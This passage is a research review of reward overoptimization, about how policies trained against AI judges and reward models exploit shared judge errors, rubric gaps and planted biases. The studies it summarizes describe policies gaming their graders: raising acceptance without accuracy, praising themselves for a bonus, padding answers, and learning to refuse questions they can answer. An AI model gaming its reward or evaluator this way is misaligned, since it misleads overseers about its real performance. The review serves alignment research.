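Mathematics problems with known answers provide a gold reward that doesn't depend on how persuasive a response is, so they can show how much AI judges' errors overlap. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems, judge its answers without an answer key, and train with DPO to prefer the ones it accepted. Zhou restricted the model's reasoning when it answered, which kept its accuracy low. During training, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

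Zhou then showed the answers to other judges. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each accepted:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| All of the first three at once | 44% | 55% |

Zhou's figures imply that if Qwen3-14B had been the gold judge, its overall acceptance rate would have risen from about 65% to 80%. This would have looked like progress, even though accuracy hadn't improved.

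Requiring several judges to agree didn't solve the problem. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three model families accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in that reward, rose from 56% to 85%. A policy trained to pass several judges apparently learns to make the kind of error that judges in general accept.

How much damage this can do depends on how often the policy is wrong. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers, so it overstates the policy's accuracy by

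(1 − a)·f − a·m

The overstatement can't exceed 1 − a. When the policy's accuracy is 20%, the judge can overstate it by up to 80 points, and in the experiment it did so by 74. When Zhou let the models reason at length, their accuracy before training was 76–88% and the overstatement was only 9–13 points. The main result therefore comes from an artificially bad policy, though any policy working on problems near the limit of its ability would be in a similar position. The failure is also not inevitable, since two of the five runs in a repetition with a Gemma policy showed no inflation.

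Best-of-n produces the same gap without any training. Zhou sampled 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and selected the one that a 1.7-billion-parameter judge rated highest. Compared with sampling a single program, this raised the judge's overstatement from 20 points to 59, while the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 27% to 29%. Best-of-16 moves the policy by at most 1.8 nats of KL divergence.

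A judge can accept far fewer wrong answers if it has to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. Qwen3-4B accepted about 1% of wrong answers this way, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. The method only works if the judge can solve the problem, and on the coding task it made the smallest judge slightly worse. It also requires a final answer to compare, which essays and advice don't have.

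*Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades a policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It acknowledges that the stronger judge isn't ground truth, but argues that a fixed bias in either judge can neither create nor remove a divergence between their score curves. This is true of a bias that adds the same amount to every score, but not of a bias towards something the policy can produce more of. If both judges give longer answers higher scores, both curves rise as the answers get longer, and the plot doesn't show a divergence that people would notice.

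### The same judges with and without a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a shared error that came from the judges' instructions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a judge checked the answer against a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to provide the gold reward.

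Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

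By this measure, a better judge helped a great deal, but policy size made little difference. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters started at about the same rate of false credit as the smaller policy, and their rates rose similarly. However, Mahmoud and colleagues ran only one training seed per setting.

They then asked the panel to compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, once with the rubrics and once without. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

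About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy's answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is only a correlation, but it fits the toy model, in which a reward that overvalues length peaks early. A gold judge that applies the same rubric as the training judge can't reveal what the rubric leaves out, however capable it is. The ratings without rubrics also come from AI judges, so they could have errors too.

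### Which errors a policy finds first

An AI judge may have many flaws, but training doesn't exploit all of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one a policy would exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the flawed pattern × share of these that the judge accepts

This is the number of undeserved rewards that the pattern receives per step at the start of training. Suppose one kind of worthless response makes up 4% of the policy's output and fools the judge 60% of the time. With 256 responses per step, it receives about six rewards. Another kind fools the judge 90% of the time but makes up only 0.3% of the output, so it receives less than one. The first kind should dominate the output sooner, although the judge is worse at detecting the second.

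To test this, they used 14 patterns of worthless response that AI judges are known to accept. Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, almost never produced these patterns unprompted, so they fine-tuned it to produce each one at a chosen rate. They then trained it on mathematics problems against seven judges. The policy exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that fooled the judge most often came first in only six of those 12 runs. In ten more runs, predictions based on exposure and recorded beforehand identified the right pattern nine times.

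A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether it would be exploited. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge accepted some of the worthless patterns much more often.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in a small policy, so the experiment doesn't show how often such failures arise naturally. But exposure could explain why the gold curve can show no sign of a flaw for hundreds of steps, if the policy rarely produces the response that would exploit it. The sudden rise in gold reward after 700 to 1,000 steps with the reasoning judges may have happened because the policy found such a response.

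*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* planted biases in the judge instead. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored each response, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. The score without the bonus served as the gold reward. A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never did in the other two, and the researchers think this is because the rewarded feature was rare in that kind of answer.

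The policy found a bias sooner if the rewarded feature tended to occur in good answers early in training. Reinforcing good answers then made the feature more common, which gave the policy more chances to earn the bonus. On both datasets, the policy discovered the biases in exact order of the strength of this association, although each dataset had only three biases to rank. A labeler's bias toward something that often accompanies quality, such as length, may therefore be one of the first that a policy exploits.

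Another AI judge didn't reliably detect the damage. The policy that learned to praise itself while training on instruction following scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5.

### Which errors spread to new questions

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, asked which of a judge's errors a policy carries over to questions it hasn't trained on. In 814 runs, they trained policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

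A policy that learns to exploit a grader's errors on individual answers gains almost no advantage on new questions. In one test, a grader with no knowledge accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. The policy learned which wrong answers were accepted on the training questions, and after training the grader accepted 83–85% of its wrong answers to those questions. On new questions, the grader accepted 35–36% of its wrong answers, as expected by chance.

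A judge's errors about a whole kind of question spread well beyond the training questions. Several judges tended to doubt correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included only 12 such capitals that the Llama policy knew. A strict Qwen judge rejected the correct answers for 11 of them, and the trained policy then refused to name 98% of the 187 other such capitals that it had known before training. It still knew most of them, since it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

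To check the cause, they took a less strict judge's verdicts and changed only the 12 about former capitals. The policy refused 5% of the other capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. A policy could also become more biased than its judge. Llama policies trained by strict judges refused 62–95% of the former capitals that their own judge would have accepted.

These results support the distinction between label noise and label bias, since the policies generalized a consistent error but not arbitrary ones. Noise still did harm. When Yue and Vance added random rejections to the answer key until the policy abstained as often as one trained by a strict judge, the Llama policy refused half of the questions about former capitals whose answers it knew. The results cover only short factual answers, with a KL penalty that kept the policies close to their starting point. In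 one attempt on a different task, the judges' rejections didn't cluster by category, so it remains unknown whether the distinction holds there.

Policies also generalize a grader's preferences about the form of an answer. In all eight runs where the grader favored long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions. If an AI labeler mistakenly favors long answers, a policy is therefore likely to learn to give longer answers in general.

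Using more judges didn't fix the problem with former capitals, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. A majority vote of five, made equally strict, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers, and the two policies trained on it refused to answer 85% and 95% of the former-capital questions whose answers they knew. If the same panel had supplied the gold reward, it would have given most of those correct answers 0 and the refusals 0.5, so the gold curve would have shown the switch to refusals as an improvement.

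## Changes to training that move the peak

A change to training that moves the peak in gold reward is a clue to which errors the policy had been exploiting. Researchers have tried using several reward models, collecting fresh labels during optimization, having the AI labeler score responses directly, and adding a few human labels to many AI ones. Most of these changes address reward-model error but not the labeler's bias.

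The height of the peak is often a better guide than its position to whether a change to training helped. In the toy model from the theory section, removing all the noise from the noisy proxy moves the peak from 32 nats to 16, but the height stays at 4. The policy reaches the same gold reward with less drift, so an earlier peak can be an improvement. Cutting the biased proxy's weight on length from 2 to 1.5, which corrects half of its error, moves the peak from 5.6 nats to 8.0 and raises its height from 2.25 to 2.78.

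### Several reward models at once

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores are combined into one reward. If the members make different mistakes, a response that gets too high a score from one probably won't get one from the rest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Thomas Coste and colleagues, tested this using Gao's design. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

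Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores. One was to take the mean, another was to take the lowest of the five scores, and the last was to penalize disagreement:

reward = mean − λ · variance

They ran best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, all three methods ended with about 30% more gold reward than a single proxy. With 25% of the labels flipped, the improvement was about 75%. That figure overstates the gain, since the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single proxy's on only about 58% of prompts. With flipped labels, gold reward still peaked and then fell when the ensemble used the mean, but not with the other two methods.

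Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe with clean labels within the range of n they could test, so they used flipped labels to make it easier to see. Their result supports AlpacaFarm's finding that random flips make the decline come sooner, and their reward models had over four times as many labels as AlpacaFarm's.

PPO was harder to fix. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it until the researchers added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. The combination lowered gold reward little or not at all, and with flipped labels it stayed stable for 10,000 steps. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as strong to prevent the decline, and the policy then gained much less gold reward.

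Disagreement among the ensemble members helps explain why this worked. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO on the mean score, but only about 20% when the reward penalized variance. So policies trained on the mean were moving towards responses that some members overrated and others didn't. Since the members differed only in their seeds, these errors came from the reward models, not the labeler.

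The seed also affected whether a single proxy overoptimized. Among the 44-million-parameter proxies trained on clean labels, gold reward did not decline under best-of-n for the one with the highest validation loss, but it did for others with lower losses. An experiment that compares one human-labeled reward model with one AI-labeled model could therefore find an earlier peak for one of them by chance.

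The ensembles could not correct the gold model's own blind spots. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO on a single proxy kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a less repetitive answer, but it put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

### Errors that every member shares

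Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human labels and a more varied ensemble. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each model five times to make reward models. For each task and size, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, but two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses from the same 16 more than half the time.

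For summaries, a larger T5 reward model provided the gold reward. Under best-of-n, responses chosen by an ensemble of reward models from five different pretraining runs beat the starting policy's responses 90% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and averaged 85.3% for single reward models. Under reinforcement learning, gold reward often fell at high KL with single reward models and with ensembles that shared a pretraining run, but rarely with ensembles whose members came from different runs.

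However, this gold model was trained on the same human labels as the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues also used as a judge PaLM 2 L, which hadn't been trained on those labels, and its ratings showed a larger decline under reinforcement learning. The gold model's scores had apparently understated the overoptimization.

Some errors survived in every ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with only about 8% in the training data. Lists were equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so the labelers showed no general taste for them, and the reward models all shared the same error. In summarization, both the summaries and the passages copied from the original posts became twice as long. The labelers did slightly prefer length and copying, and training greatly amplified this preference.

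Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models often extrapolate in the same way when responses are far from their training data. The models in an ensemble then give the same wrong score, so a penalty for disagreement has no effect.

With AI labels, there is a further reason for the members to agree. If they all learn from one labeler, each member's score is roughly

gold reward + labeler's bias + member's own error

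Averaging the reward models in an ensemble reduces reward-model error, including error caused by label noise, if the members' errors are independent. It doesn't reduce the labeler's bias, because every member has the same bias. That bias also adds nothing to the variance between members.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a version of this for the ideal tilt. They assume that the same random process produces each ensemble member independently and that all rewards are bounded. As the ensemble grows, the policy's gold reward then approaches that of a policy optimized for the process's average reward. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members. A large ensemble is therefore about as good as the gold reward if the average equals it, but if the members share a bias, the policy ends up optimized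 for the biased reward. The guarantee also weakens with harder optimization, because the constant in the bound can grow exponentially as the KL penalty is relaxed.

Training each ensemble member on labels from a different AI labeler would help only if the labelers had different biases. The five judges in Yue and Vance's panel mostly rejected the same correct answers, so different labelers may share biases.

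An alternative that uses less compute is to have one reward model estimate the uncertainty of its scores and to penalize responses whose scores are uncertain. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), this kept training stable for longer than the other reward models tested. The policy learned to refuse harmless questions when trained with an ordinary reward model, but not with this one. But a reward model can give low uncertainty estimates even where it has learned a bias from thousands of consistent labels, so this method has the same limitation.

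### Fresh labels during optimization

A reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy's responses drift from the reward model's training data. One remedy is to train in rounds. After some optimization, the labeler compares responses from the current policy, the developer trains a new reward model on those comparisons, and optimization resumes.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning equation to predict how much this would help. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances, measured as d = √KL, add up. If k rounds cover a total distance of d, each round covers d/k and gains

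(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k))

Multiplying by k gives the total:

R = d · (α − β log d + β log k)

This is βd·log k more than a single round would gain over the same distance. The α term doesn't change, so fresh labels shouldn't help with regressional Goodhart, where the proxy is merely noisy.

The extra term has the same effect as raising α by β log k. In the formula for the peak, this multiplies both the distance and the height by k. In the invented example where gold reward peaked at 1.79 after 20 nats, four rounds would bring the peak to about 7.2 after 321 nats, with each round adding as much gold reward as the first.

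Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for large k because their equation breaks down at very small distances. The assumption that distances add is also questionable. If two rounds each cover a distance of 2 and the second keeps pushing the policy in the same direction, the total distance is 4, or 16 nats. If the second round changes the policy in an unrelated way, it is more natural to add the KL divergences, which gives only 8 nats.

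*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Lorenz Wolf and colleagues, comes closest to a test. Its experiment had four rounds, and AlpacaFarm's gold model labeled responses to 1,000 prompts in each. Most of the proxies had 70 million parameters. Each round had 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty, enough to push the policy well past its peak in the first round.

The best recipe was to train each new reward model on all the labels collected so far and restart the policy from the reference policy. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and fell below zero, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL. The improvements got smaller after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in the fourth.

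Gao's formula adds each round's distance to the distance from earlier rounds, so it doesn't quite fit a policy that restarts. The closest match is continuing from the previous round's policy, which did worst of all. That policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves little for the optimizer to select from. However, this wasn't a fair test of Gao's formula, because they didn't stop each round at its peak, as anyone following the formula would.

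They also tried starting each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies. Results improved steadily from round to round, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

By the fourth round, the best recipe had four times as many labels as in the first, which could explain some of its improvement, since more labels reduce overoptimization even when they aren't fresh. But reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 labels also did much better than those in the first round and avoided the collapse, so fresh labels helped even without an increase in their number. Using all 4,000 labels helped more, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

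Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from different rounds by averaging either their scores or their weights. This was no better overall than using the newest model alone when the proxies had 70 million parameters, but at 160 million parameters the ensembles came close to the results of training on all the labels.

The improvement from fresh labels is good evidence that the policy had been exploiting reward-model error on unfamiliar responses. Because the gold model was also the labeler, the experiment could not measure the effect of labeler error. If an AI labeler overrates long answers and the policy has learned to write them, the labeler will give them high ratings again in the next round. Only a different labeler, such as a person, could correct the mistake.

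AI labels are much cheaper than human labels, so a developer with a fixed budget could run many more rounds with them. The developer might end up with less reward-model error but more label bias than with human labels.

### No reward model at all

Direct-RLAIF eliminates reward-model error because it uses the AI labeler's own 1-to-10 ratings as the reward. It averages the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the labeler assigns to each, and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1.

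Lee and colleagues compared this with canonical RLAIF on Reddit summaries, using PaLM 2 XS as the labeler in both cases. Human raters judged the finished policies:

| Comparison | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical RLAIF beats starting model | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scoring beats starting model | 74% | 65% |
| Direct scoring beats canonical RLAIF | 60% | 56% |

For helpful dialogue, the directly scored policy beat the starting model 66% of the time, even though the starting model was itself the labeler.

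Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons why direct scoring did better on summaries. A reward model copies the labeler imperfectly, and it becomes "stale" as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. Both are forms of reward-model error, so the result suggests that this error limited the canonical policy's performance.

But the labeler's task also differed between the two methods. In canonical RLAIF, it compared two summaries, and their order strongly affected its choices. In direct scoring, it rated one summary at a time, so order could not affect the rating. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better labels. To separate the two effects, one could train a reward model to predict the labeler's 1-to-10 ratings and compare the resulting policy with the one trained by direct scoring.

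Direct scoring keeps all of the labeler's errors and may make them easier to exploit, because the labeler has to judge whatever strange responses the policy produces. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, an AI judge scored a policy's mathematics solutions without a reward model, and accuracy still peaked and then fell, so labeler error alone can cause overoptimization.

Lee and colleagues had people rate only one checkpoint from each run, so it's unclear whether direct scoring moved the peak to a larger KL, raised it, or did both.

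### A few human labels among many AI labels

Human labels are the most direct way to correct an AI labeler's bias, and a developer may not need many of them. One approach is to have people label a random sample of the pairs and use the differences to adjust the training loss. A common form of this correction is

corrected loss = average loss with AI labels, over all pairs + average of (loss with human label − loss with AI label), over the sample

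The second average estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. If the AI prefers long answers more than people do, the difference will show up in the sample, and the correction will, on average, remove it from the whole dataset. A small sample gives a noisy estimate, so the correction replaces some label bias with label noise.

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a correction from causal inference to image generators. With far fewer human labels, the corrected models were competitive with models trained only on human labels. The correction helped most when the AI labels differed most from human labels, as one would expect if it was removing labeler error. These results compare finished models, so they don't show whether the correction delays a decline.

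Another weakness of a random sample is that it can reveal only the biases that affect responses already in the dataset. If optimization later produces a new kind of response that the AI labeler overrates, the correction won't cover it unless people label some of those responses too.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) concentrates human effort on difficult cases. People check a small set of preference pairs, and language models label a much larger set. The developers look for more pairs like those on which the current reward model is wrong or unsure. Later, a reward model trained only on the human-verified pairs helps filter the data, with no further human work. This can reduce both kinds of error, but it corrects the labels before the policy is optimized. RLTHF, the method that Xu and colleagues tested, also corrects labels before optimization, and it was evaluated only on finished policies.

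*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyzes corrections made during optimization, though for automatic answer checkers instead of preference labels. If a checker accepts both a correct answer and a wrong one, its feedback doesn't distinguish them, so training on that feedback alone can't suppress the wrong answer without also losing the correct one.

The proposed remedy is to audit answers that the checker accepted to see whether they are correct. Audits can suppress wrong answers and promote correct ones if the correction is strong enough to overcome training's drift towards errors. The same reasoning probably applies to an AI labeler, with people as the auditors. A human label on a response that the AI overrated can expose a bias that more labels from the same AI can't, because they all share it.

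A non-exhaustive literature search up to December 2026 found no experiment that adds a few human labels to many AI preference labels and then tracks human ratings as optimization increases. It is therefore unknown how many human labels are needed to raise the peak, or whether people would have to keep supplying them as the policy changes.
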